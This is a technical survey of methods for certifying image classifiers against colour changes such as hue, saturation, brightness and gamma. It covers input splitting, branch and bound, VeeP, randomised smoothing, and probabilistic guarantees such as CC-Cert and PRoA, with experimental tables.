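If a verifier splits the range of each colour parameter into 100 pieces, it needs 100 passes per image for one parameter, 10,000 for two and a million for three. One parameter is easy to handle, two are practical with fast hardware, and three are already difficult.

Splitting the input range is impractical when every pixel can vary independently, because halving each interval of a CIFAR-10 image even once gives 2^3072 boxes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this kind of splitting intractable for image classification and notes that many recent verifiers split ReLUs instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that such a split treats non-negative and non-positive ReLU inputs as separate cases, with tighter bounds in each.

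In a semantic perturbation layer, splitting a ReLU can be equivalent to splitting the parameter range. For example, the hue layer contains ReLUs such as r(h′ − 1), whose input changes sign at a particular hue shift. Splitting that ReLU cuts the parameter range at that shift.

### Explicit and implicit splitting

Mohapatra and colleagues call the simple method explicit splitting. It runs a full pass on every piece, so the time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. They found that a few pieces were enough for colour. The average certified range grew 2.8 to 4.5 times for hue and 2.4 to 5.2 times for lightness. For saturation it grew 2.3 to 3.1 times on CIFAR-10 but only 6% and 14% on the two GTSRB networks, where the unsplit ranges were already close to the grid-search limit. After splitting, only two averages were still well below that limit, at 67% and 77% of it, both for hue on fully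 connected CIFAR-10 networks.

Implicit splitting takes less computation because the verifier constructs its bounding matrices once instead of once per part. The verifier divides the range into parts and computes the interval of each neuron's input on every part. It then merges these intervals, taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, and draws a single pair of lines for all the parts. The merged intervals are tighter than those from the undivided range.

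All the parts share the same lines, so this still counts as one pass and the theorem about mixtures still applies. Mohapatra and colleagues found that adding more implicit parts eventually stops helping, and they suggest that this is why.

They developed implicit splitting for rotation, which would otherwise have needed about 40,000 explicit pieces. On one MNIST network, ten implicit parts raised the average certified rotation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Using explicit pieces of half a degree, each divided into 100 implicit parts, raised it to 46 degrees, compared with 51 for the grid search. They used explicit splitting alone for hue, saturation and lightness because those changes are much closer to linear.

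### Branch and bound

Splitting the range into equal pieces requires choosing their width in advance. The width has to suit the most difficult part of the range, which makes the pieces needlessly narrow everywhere else. Branch and bound adjusts the widths during the proof. It starts with the whole range and keeps halving any piece for which it cannot prove robustness.

With two or more parameters, the verifier must also choose which side of a piece to cut. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe two common rules. One cuts the longest side. The other, which they often prefer, multiplies the length of each side by the steepness of the lower bound in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. Suppose a piece is 0.4 wide in brightness and 0.1 wide in contrast, and the bound has slopes of 0.5 and 6 respectively.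 The products are 0.2 and 0.6, so the second rule cuts the contrast side, although it is shorter.

The drawback of branch and bound is the time it spends on pieces that are too wide to verify. If a range needs 64 equal pieces, the method makes 127 attempts, of which 63 fail. The failures can also be the slowest attempts, because some verifiers do extra work to refine loose bounds.

### Predicting the next piece

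Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, VeeP, tries to avoid both kinds of waste. It starts from the unchanged picture and works outwards, choosing each piece from its experience with the previous ones. For a piece of width w it predicts two quantities:

speed = a·w·e^(−βw)

margin = p + q·e^(γw)

The speed is the width proved per second. As pieces get wider, the speed rises at first because each piece covers more of the range, then falls as the verifier takes longer. The margin is the lower bound on the predicted class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other score, and the proof succeeds if the margin is positive. Both formulas are empirical fits to how verifiers with linear bounds behave.

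VeeP chooses the width w that maximizes predicted speed while keeping the predicted margin positive. Predicted speed peaks at w = 1/β. If the predicted margin is negative at that width, VeeP uses the widest piece whose predicted margin is still positive. It then trims the piece slightly as a precaution, and shortens it further if a narrower piece has recently failed.

To fit the curves, VeeP reuses the measurements from its last two steps. The margin curve has three unknowns, so it needs a third point, the margin at width zero. This is the classifier's lead on the picture at the current edge of the proved range, which takes one ordinary run of the network to compute. VeeP also shifts the two older margins by however much this lead has changed since they were measured.

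Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen follow the method on an ImageNet picture and a network called AlexNetTiny, with a target brightness shift of 0.2:

1. VeeP has no measurements yet, so it starts with a preset width of 0.0001. The verifier proves the piece.
2. The second preset width is 0.001. The verifier proves this too, and the certificate now reaches 0.0011.
3. The classifier's lead at 0.0011 is 1.52. VeeP fits its curves to this value and the two earlier steps, and predicts a width of 0.0028. The proof succeeds and extends the certificate to 0.0039.

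VeeP continues in this way until it reaches 0.2. If every later piece were also 0.0028 wide, it would need about 70 more.

A bad prediction makes verification slower but cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier must still verify every piece of the range. The method covers only one direction from the original picture, so certifying both darker and brighter versions takes two runs.

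For two parameters, VeeP covers the range with squares, row by row. In an MNIST example with brightness and contrast each running from 0 to 0.08, the first square was 0.018 wide. At that width, covering either parameter alone would take five pieces, and covering both together 25 squares.

### How much time VeeP saves

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with branch and bound and with splitting the range into equal pieces, which they call uniform splitting. All three methods used the same colour layers and the same verifier, GPUPoly, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors. Storing every weight of a colour layer for ImageNet would have taken more than 60 GB of memory, but most of the weights are zero, so the researchers stored only the nonzero ones.

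The networks had 50,000 to 600,000 neurons and included fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, residual networks for CIFAR-10, and versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional design, for ImageNet. Most runs used one NVIDIA A100 GPU for at most 90 minutes. Runs on the two largest networks, and runs on ResNetTiny that varied brightness and contrast together, used all eight of the server's A100s for up to three hours.

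For each picture, the target was the smallest colour change at which a grid search found a failure, which no valid certificate can exceed. On the smaller networks, VeeP certified 96% of the range up to this target on average, in 29 minutes. Branch and bound certified 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting certified 73% in 62 minutes. The table gives seven of the fourteen comparisons, each an average over 50 pictures.

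| Network and change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected: brightness | 100% in 2 min | 100% in 12 min | 100% in 13 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny: brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny: hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny: brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
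| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny: brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny: hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny: lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |

The averages include the brightness-and-contrast row, which had the longer limit and more hardware. Leaving it out raises the averages of both older methods to about 77% and barely changes VeeP's.

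VeeP's advantage is mainly that it is faster. In six of the fourteen comparisons, branch and bound also certified the full range but took roughly two to six times as long. In the others it certified a low share of the range, probably largely because of the time limit. The difference in certified share was largest for lightness on the full AlexNet, where VeeP certified 93% of the range and branch and bound 3%, although this test used only ten pictures.

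Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also ran the methods without a time limit, for brightness and saturation on ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny. VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as a simulated ideal method that was given the best width for every step in advance, so better predictions of the next width could save little more time on these tasks. Larger savings would require faster or tighter bounds, or doing more in each pass.

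### When the narrowest piece fails

VeeP never tries a piece narrower than 0.00001. If it cannot prove robustness on a piece of that width, it stops and assumes the piece contains a failure. The certificate up to that point is valid even if this assumption is wrong, but the claim that the certificate is as large as possible depends on it.

The assumption is usually reasonable. For brightness, 0.00001 is about 1/400 of the step between neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image. Bounds over such a narrow piece should be very tight, so a failed proof suggests that the classifier's lead is almost zero. But if the lead came close to zero and then grew again without crossing it, VeeP would stop there and report too small a range. The comparison with the grid search limits how much this can matter on average, since VeeP usually got close to a colour change that alters the label.

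### Faster splitting since 2025

VeeP verifies pieces one at a time because it uses earlier steps to predict each piece's width. Newer verifiers process many pieces at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands on a single graphics processor. Failed attempts add less time when they run in parallel with successful ones, so predicting the right width may now save less time than it did in 2022. Li, Zhong and colleagues apply their method to control systems, though, and far fewer pieces would probably fit in memory for an image network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

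*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the partial results of failed attempts. Suppose a pass over brightness shifts from 0 to 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.3 − b on the lead. The pass fails because the bound is −0.1 at b = 0.4, but it still proves that the lead is positive for every shift below 0.3. Ordinary branch and bound doesn't use this result and tests the ranges from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4. Clip-and-Verify removes the part already proved and tests only the range from 0.3 to 0.4.

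The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the piece to the smallest box that contains everything still unproved. Complete clipping uses the exact unproved region to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, which takes more computation. With one colour parameter, the unproved region left by such a bound is an interval, so relaxed clipping should lose nothing.

The number of pieces is a poor guide to the running time. Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three sets of problems with splittable inputs, none of which involves colour. On a set of control problems, complete clipping cut the number of pieces by 96%, from 142 million to 5 million, but cut the time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it cut the pieces by 79% and the time from 281 to 169 seconds. On the third set, nn4sys, it halved the number of pieces but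 almost doubled the time, whereas relaxed clipping saved about a quarter of the time.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, join proofs instead of splitting them. Their system verifies the l∞ balls around several images together, which was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying them one by one. Joining the balls at the pixel level made most of the proofs fail, because the combined set included too many images outside the balls. The system therefore handles each ball separately through the first layers and joins them deeper in the network, where images of the same class look more alike. The same idea might work for neighbouring pieces of a colour range, which are much more similar than two different photographs, but the experiments cover only pixel noise.

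## Can smoothing and sampling cover gamma, hue, saturation and combined changes?

Randomised smoothing works for brightness because two brightness shifts in a row equal one shift of their combined size. Li and colleagues call such a change resolvable. If someone shifts a picture by 0.1 and the smoothed classifier then adds random shifts of its own, the base classifier, which is the ordinary network inside the smoothed one, sees the original picture under random shifts centred on 0.1 instead of 0. The two sets of shifts overlap heavily, so a class that wins the vote clearly on one set cannot lose it on the other. By Li and colleagues' theorem for brightness, normally distributed shifts of standard deviation σ give a certificate for every shift smaller than

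(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the limit is a shift of 0.49.

Brightness and contrast together are also resolvable if nothing is clipped, because two changes of the form (1 + c)x + b in a row equal a single change of the same form. Other colour changes combine differently or not at all, and each needs its own treatment.

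### Gamma correction and parameters that multiply

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, extended smoothing to changes whose parameters multiply. Their main case is gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power γ. A γ below 1 brightens the picture and a γ above 1 darkens it. For example, the value 0.25 becomes 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.06 at γ = 2. Black and white stay where they are, so gamma correction never needs clipping. Two corrections in a row multiply their powers:

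(x^γ)^β = x^(γβ)

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the brightness theorem already applies to log γ. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the powers directly from a Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution over the positive numbers. They scale it so that half the draws fall below 1, which makes the probability of a draw below z equal to 1 − 2^(−z²).

The certificate assumes the worst possible base classifier. Suppose the correct class wins 90% of the vote. For darkening, the worst classifier is right for every power up to some t and wrong above it. Since 90% of draws must fall below t, t is 1.82. If the picture has already been darkened by γ, a draw β gives a total power of βγ, and the classifier is right when β is below 1.82/γ. This holds for more than half the draws as long as 1.82/γ is above 1, so the certificate extends to γ = 1.82. The same argument for brightening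 gives a lower limit of 0.39. In general, the lower limit is √(−log₂ p_A) and the upper limit is √(−log₂(1 − p_A)), where p_A is the correct class's share of the vote.

| Share of the vote (p_A) | Certified range of γ |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 to 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 to 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 to 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 to 2.58 |

These ranges allow more brightening than darkening. At a share of 0.9, γ can fall by a factor of 2.6 but rise by a factor of only 1.8. A normal distribution over log γ would give equal factors in both directions. On CIFAR-10, the Rayleigh distribution gave higher certified accuracy for small gamma factors than uniform, normal and Laplace distributions over log γ, though not for every factor.

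The main benefit of smoothing here was the guarantee rather than added robustness. In Muravev and Petiushko's tests on a fine grid of gamma values, the smoothed classifier was about as robust as an ordinary network trained on gamma-corrected images.

Rounding is the weak point, because once pixel values are rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, two successive gamma corrections are no longer equivalent to a single one. At γ = 2, every stored value from 0 to 11 becomes 0. A second correction with γ = 0.5 should restore the original values, but it leaves all these pixels black.

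Muravev and Petiushko smooth twice to deal with this. They measure how far rounding moves a picture in the l2 norm, and find that for γ between 0.86 and 1.15 the distance is at most 0.18 in 90% of cases. They then add pixel noise to make the base classifier robust to changes of that size, and smooth the result over gamma. Every gamma draw needs its own set of noise draws, which multiplies the running time. The 10% of cases with larger rounding errors, plus 1% for measurement uncertainty, take at least 11 percentage points off the winner's share of the vote, so the classifier needs about 71% to certify a range that would otherwise need 60%. Certified accuracy dropped considerably as a result. This is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it assumes that new pictures have rounding errors like those of the training pictures.

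### A network that imitates the transformation

Many changes don't combine into a single change of the same type. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles these by training a surrogate, a second neural network that imitates the transformation. The surrogate converts the picture into one list of numbers and the parameter into another, adds the two lists, and turns the sum back into a picture.

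Because of the addition in the middle, a change of parameter acts inside the surrogate much like a brightness shift. The resemblance is imperfect. When the surrogate processes its own output a second time, the list for that output may differ from the sum that produced it. Hao and colleagues cover the mismatch by adding a second kind of random noise to the lists. The certificate then covers every parameter smaller than

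(1/2M)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where M = max √(1/σ₁² + m²/σ₂²).

Here σ₁ is the spread of the random parameters, σ₂ is the spread of the added noise, and m measures the mismatch per unit of the parameter. The maximum runs over the parameter range. If m is zero, the formula matches the one for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.3, σ₂ = 0.2 and m = 1, the earlier limit of 0.49 falls to 0.27. More added noise would make this drop smaller, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, and Hao and colleagues got their best results with moderate values of both σ₁ and σ₂.

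This certifies the classifier against the surrogate's images, which differ slightly from the real ones, so a further theorem corrects for the difference. If the surrogate's image is always within an l2 distance ε of the real one, a certified limit of R for the surrogate gives a certified limit of at least R(1 − Aε) for the real transformation. The constant A depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers respond to their inputs, not on the classifier. For example, if Aε is 0.1, a limit of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45.

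The theorem requires ε to bound the surrogate's error throughout the range. Testing the surrogate on many pictures shows its typical error but doesn't prove this bound. Without a proof, the certificate is conditional on the surrogate being as accurate as it appeared in tests. The mismatch term M must be a true maximum for the same reason.

Hao and colleagues used the method to certify 25% to 45% of CIFAR-10 images against defocus blur, rotational blur, zoom blur and pixelation, for which earlier smoothing methods had no certificates. The only colour change in their results is brightness with contrast, where two successive changes already combine into one of the same kind. Almost-grey pixels would be hard for a surrogate to model under additive saturation shifts, because their new tint can depend on a single step in one channel. The surrogate would either get these pixels wrong, which increases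 ε, or respond very steeply to tiny differences, which is likely to increase A.

### Following the vote along a path

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) keeps the real transformation and computes the certificate numerically. It covers any resolvable change, including combinations of several parameters.

Let h be the correct class's share of the vote on the unchanged picture. The other classes together have the remaining share, 1 − h, and the label can change only if that share rises to one half. If it starts at 0.1 and there is a limit on how fast it can rise, it must stay below one half for some distance. The limit depends on both the current share and the position β along the path, so Korzh and colleagues bound the slope by a product of two functions, p for the share and g for the position. They then measure the share on a new scale, ξ, chosen so that p drops out.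 On that scale the share can rise no faster than g(β), and adding up g along the path gives ĝ(β), the most that it can gain. The classifier is certified along the whole path if

ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h),

where the right-hand side is the distance, on the new scale, from the other classes' starting share to one half. For brightness with normally distributed shifts, g is 1 and ξ is σΦ⁻¹, and the condition reduces to β < σΦ⁻¹(h). This is the brightness limit given earlier, with p_A = h and p_B = 1 − h.

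Most combinations have no such simple formula, so the program estimates p and g by sampling. It again looks for the worst base classifier, which here is the one whose vote for a given class rises fastest. Each random draw has a weight that measures how much more likely the draw becomes as β moves. Among classifiers that give the class 10% of the vote, the worst is the one that votes for it on the 10% of draws with the highest weights. The program therefore sorts the weights, adds up the top 10% and divides by the total number of draws. It repeats this for other shares and for a grid of parameter values, and interpolates between them. For contrast with brightness on ImageNet, this preparation took 170 seconds, and the result can be reused for every picture.

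The sampled bounds are not a strict proof. The theorem holds if p and g are true upper bounds, but the program uses estimates that may be slightly too low. The stated 99.9% confidence covers only the vote share, which is estimated from 1,000 draws per picture. Korzh and colleagues analyse the other errors and show that the curves barely change as the number of samples grows, but they don't add an error margin to the certificate. By a standard inequality, estimating the distribution of the weights to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence would take about 38,000 draws, and to within 0.001 about 3.8 million. Even this would not directly bound the error in the inverse of the distribution, which the calculation also uses.

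A smaller gap arises when two parameters vary, because each check covers only one path, from the unchanged picture to one combination of parameters, and a box contains infinitely many combinations. Korzh and colleagues check a grid of combinations and report that 11, 41 and 101 points per parameter give nearly the same certified accuracy, so the certificates are probably very close to what a rigorous calculation would give. Neither gap arises for brightness alone, where the exact formula is known.

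The benefit is a wider choice of combinations. Gamma correction followed by a contrast multiplier c turns x into c·x^γ. A second such change gives

c′(c·x^γ)^γ′ = c′c^γ′·x^(γγ′),

which has the same form, so the pair is resolvable. Korzh and colleagues certified 62% of their ImageNet test pictures for γ from 0.8 to 1.4 together with multipliers from 0.6 to 2. Gamma with a brightness shift is different, because (x^γ + b)^γ′ is in general not a single power of x plus a constant.

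Combining changes also makes voting harder, because the base classifier has to recognise pictures altered in several ways at once. The share of its votes for the correct class may fall below one half, and then the method cannot certify anything. This happened often when a wide range of contrast changes was combined with shifting the picture horizontally or vertically.

### Why hue should be easy

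The main experiments in these three papers cover brightness, contrast, gamma, blur and geometric changes, but not hue or saturation. Hue and saturation were probably left out partly because later researchers tested the same changes as Li and colleagues so that they could compare results. The mathematics is no obstacle to covering hue. The argument below is derived from the brightness theorem and is not a result from any of these papers.

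In HSL, shifting hue by ε and then by δ is the same as shifting it once by ε + δ around the colour wheel. A hue shift doesn't change a pixel's largest and smallest channel values, so every value stays between 0 and 1 and nothing needs clipping. Grey pixels don't change. Apart from rounding, hue shifts therefore combine exactly, and the brightness theorem applies with hue in place of brightness. If σ is one hue unit (60 degrees) and the vote shares are 0.95 and 0.05, the certificate covers shifts of up to 1.64 units, or 99 degrees, in both directions. With σ at two units, a share of 0.94 covers the whole wheel, because no hue is more than three units away.

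Smoothing does better still if the classifier draws its random hue shifts uniformly from the whole wheel. Whatever hue shift someone applies beforehand, the random shifts then produce exactly the same mixture of pictures, so the vote shares don't change. This makes the prediction fully hue-invariant, even if the winning class has only a narrow lead. In practice the classifier has to estimate the vote from a sample, and identifying the winner with confidence takes a larger sample when the lead is narrow.

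Averaging over evenly spaced hue shifts instead of random ones would remove the sampling error but would not cover the whole hue wheel. An average over 12 shifts spaced half a unit apart stays exactly the same only when the applied shift is a multiple of half a unit.

A classifier that is fully invariant to hue shifts cannot distinguish objects that differ only by a hue shift, such as red and green versions of the same plain sign. It can still use differences in hue within an image, because the shift rotates every pixel's hue by the same angle.

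Hue changes can also be combined with brightness and contrast changes. Adding the same amount to all three channels, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves a pixel's hue unchanged. A hue shift gives the same result before or after these changes, as long as nothing is clipped. A smoothed classifier could therefore draw hue uniformly while drawing brightness and contrast from their usual distributions. Any certificate it obtained for brightness and contrast would then hold at every hue. This doesn't work for gamma correction, because it changes hue. For example, squaring the channels of an orange pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2 changes its hue from 20 degrees to 12.

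### Why saturation is harder

Because of clipping, two additive saturation shifts in a row do not always have the same effect as a single shift by their sum. For example, a shift of +0.5 takes a pixel with a saturation of 0.8 to the maximum of 1, and a shift of −0.5 then takes it to 0.5. A single shift by their sum, zero, would leave it at 0.8.

Clipping at zero is worse because it erases the pixel's hue. A pixel with a saturation of 0.2 turns grey after a shift of −0.3, and no later shift can restore its colour. Lightness shifts have the same problem at black and white. The brightness theorem therefore does not apply to saturation or lightness shifts over any range that clips some of the pixels. Most photographs contain some pixels that are almost grey, so even a small reduction in saturation can clip them.

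Multiplying the saturation avoids most of this. A factor t moves each channel value v of a pixel with lightness l to

l + t(v − l).

The lightness stays the same, so applying two such changes in a row multiplies their factors, as with gamma corrections. Grey pixels stay grey, and the formula never divides by the saturation. The Rayleigh limits in the table above therefore apply to saturation factors as well. A vote share of 0.9 would cover every factor from 0.39 to 1.82. This is again a derivation, and none of the papers discussed here tests it.

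In the lower part of that range, the certificate should also hold for real pictures, apart from rounding. Reducing the saturation keeps every channel between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier can leave the results of its own random factors unclipped. Increasing the saturation may push some channels outside that interval, and the certificate then covers the unclipped picture rather than the clipped one that image software would produce. The range also excludes complete grey, because certifying a factor of 0 would require a vote share of 1.

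### Guarantees about random changes

The methods above aim to cover every parameter value in a range. A weaker guarantee limits the share of values at which the classifier fails. *PROVEN* (2018) introduced this kind of guarantee for random pixel noise, and two later methods apply it to colour. Both need only the outputs of an ordinary, unsmoothed network.

Smoothing and the weaker guarantee both rely on randomly drawn parameters. Smoothing uses the draws to estimate a vote, and a theorem then covers every parameter in the range. Its 0.1% chance of error is the chance that this estimate is wrong. Under the weaker guarantee, some parameters may fail even if every estimate is correct.

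Suppose brightness shifts are drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, and a network fails only for shifts between 0.2500 and 0.2504. The failing interval is 0.0004 wide out of 0.8, so a random shift fails with probability 0.05%. It would be correct to say that the failure probability is below 0.1%, but a certificate for the whole range would be false because a shift of 0.2502 changes the label, and someone who can choose the shift may find it.

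How much this matters depends on how finely the parameter can vary. If brightness changed only in steps of 1/255, the range would contain 205 shifts, each with a probability of about 0.5%. A failure probability below 0.1% would then rule out any failure, although testing all 205 shifts would be simpler. With two such parameters there would be 42,025 combinations, and a failure probability below 0.1% would no longer rule out a single failing combination.

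### CC-Cert

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, bound the failure probability by measuring how much the network's outputs move. The network gives each class a probability. Let d be half the gap between its two highest probabilities on the unchanged picture, and let Z be the largest change in any class's probability after a random colour change. The label cannot change while Z is below d, because the leader loses less than half the gap and its rival gains less than half. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability that Z reaches d. For any positive number t, this satisfies

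P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

The average E(e^(tZ)) is unknown, so the program estimates it from 200 random changes and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It does this 30 times, takes the highest result and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

Pautov and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset. The table compares the share of pictures for which a grid search found no successful attack with the share for which the bound on the failure probability was below one in 10,000 or one in 10 billion. Networks labelled "augmented" were trained on altered pictures.

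| Dataset, change and network | Grid search | Below 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40%, ordinary | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40%, augmented | 65.0% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40%, ordinary | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40%, augmented | 88.0% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, both, augmented | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, brightness ±50%, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
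| MNIST, contrast ±50%, ordinary | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, both, ordinary | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rows for both changes together look odd, since Hao and colleagues certify 82.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures for brightness and contrast over the same ±40%. Clipping is a likely explanation. Halving the values of an MNIST digit and then subtracting 0.5 leaves nothing above zero, so clipping turns the picture completely black. A classifier gives all black pictures the same label, so it can be right for only one of the ten digits, which fits an accuracy of 8.4%. The smoothing theorem deals with unclipped values, which preserve the digit as negative numbers.

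The column for one in 10 billion needs caution because it depends on an assumption. CC-Cert uses only 6,000 random changes per picture. Counting failures alone would take about 70 billion draws, with no failures observed, to establish a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ at 99.9% confidence. CC-Cert instead assumes that e^(tZ) doesn't vary too much, specifically that its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Under that assumption, the chance that the bound is too low is about 5 in 10¹⁵.

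A rare, abrupt failure breaks the assumption. Suppose most brightness shifts leave the outputs unchanged, but one in 10,000 flips the label. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 draws hits a failing shift. The program then measures no change and reports a bound close to zero, when the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The bound is much more trustworthy for a network whose outputs change gradually with the colour parameter, because the draws would show the lead shrinking before it disappears.

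For scaling combined with brightness on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network has a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ on 10.4% of pictures, but a grid search finds failures on all but 10.2%. If both figures come from the same 500 pictures, the search found a failure on at least one picture with that bound. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

### PRoA

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses a simpler bound that needs no assumption about how the outputs vary. For each random change, it records only whether Z stayed below d. It certifies a picture if the share of successes, minus an error margin, is at least 95%. It therefore allows a failure rate of up to 5%, far higher than CC-Cert allows.

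PRoA keeps drawing until it can decide. Ordinary error margins become invalid if someone checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good, so Zhang and colleagues use one that stays valid whenever the sampling stops. After n draws, with a chance of error δ, it is

√((0.6·log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/δ)/1.8) / n).

If every draw succeeds, this margin falls to 5% after about 3,800 draws at 99.99% confidence. Pictures near the 5% threshold take longer.

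The experiments cover hue, saturation, and brightness combined with contrast. Saturation is defined in HSV, so the results are not directly comparable with those for HSL. The table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 99.99% confidence, for an ordinary network and one trained to resist small l2 changes.

| Change | Ordinary: grid search | Ordinary: PRoA | l2-trained: grid search | l2-trained: PRoA |
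|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue ±90° | 76.9% | 79.6% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Saturation ±30% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 74.5% | 80.3% |
| Brightness and contrast ±30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 31.5% | 35.7% |

For combined brightness and contrast changes, PRoA certifies 84.1% of pictures on the ordinary network, but the grid search finds no failure on only 72.6%. If both figures cover the same pictures, at least 11.5% of them have a PRoA certificate despite a known combination of brightness and contrast that changes the label. As in the invented example above, this is consistent with PRoA's guarantee, because a 5% tolerance allows a network to fail at every brightness shift from 0.36 to 0.4 in a range of ±0.4.

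Whether such failures are acceptable depends on which changes occur in use. The 5% refers to the distribution from which PRoA draws its parameters. If a camera is used mostly at dusk, the failing shifts could occur much more often than one time in 20.

Training against small l2 changes made the network considerably less robust to all three colour changes, most of all to brightness with contrast.

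Zhang and colleagues also tested four pretrained ImageNet networks on 500 images, with a one in 10 billion chance of error for each certificate.

| Network | Hue | Saturation | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 48% | 72% | 62% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57% | 81% | 65% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 63% | 86% | 40% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-Base) | 54% | 73% | 34% |

ResNetV2-50 does best on hue and saturation but falls more than 20 points behind the two smaller networks on brightness with contrast, so a network's result for one colour change is a poor guide to its result for another. On one desktop graphics card, the average time per picture for these colour changes ranged from 5 seconds for hue on MobileNetV2 to 71 seconds for brightness with contrast on the vision transformer.

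## What makes a network easier to certify?

How much a method can certify depends heavily on the network. A developer can make a network easier to certify by training it on colour changes, or by designing it so that colour changes cancel out before it assigns a label.

### Training on recoloured pictures

In smoothing, the base classifier has to recognise pictures much darker or brighter than those in an ordinary training set. Li and colleagues therefore train it on randomly altered pictures, a technique called augmentation. They usually draw the colour parameters from the same distribution that they later use for smoothing.

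Training can also include consistency regularisation, a penalty that grows when the network gives different answers to differently altered copies of one picture. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a bright copy and 0.3 on a dark copy, training with the penalty brings the two values closer. This can increase the winning class's share of the vote, which certifies larger changes. With a standard deviation σ of 0.4, a vote share of 80% certifies brightness shifts up to 0.34, and a share of 95% certifies shifts up to 0.66.

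The extra training can be short. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a ready-made network for two more passes through the data. They trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, for 100 and 150 passes.

None of their ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) removes the consistency penalty, so its separate contribution is unknown. Their results do show that training as a whole matters. They applied the same smoothing to three CIFAR-10 networks and tried to certify them against combined blur, translation, brightness and contrast changes. Their own network reached a certified accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 0.4% for one trained with AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation method. On ImageNet, their network reached 32.8% and the other two 0%.

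The benefit did not extend to saturation changes, which the training did not include. On CIFAR-10 images with a severe saturation change, the specially trained network was 63.6% accurate, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary one.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

For brightness and contrast, the smoothed classifiers lose little accuracy on unaltered pictures:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Smoothed for brightness | Smoothed for brightness and contrast |
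|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The largest loss in accuracy, 2.2 percentage points, is 11 of the 500 test pictures. On ImageNet, smoothing for rotations of up to 30 degrees reduced accuracy far more, to 46.2%.

A larger σ lowers the vote share needed to certify a given range, but it also makes the altered pictures harder to classify correctly. The ImageNet results below use the same σ in training and smoothing, and the required vote share follows from the brightness formula.

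| σ | Vote share needed for brightness ±40% | Clean accuracy in the brightness test | Certified accuracy, brightness ±40% | Certified accuracy, contrast ±40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 65.0% |

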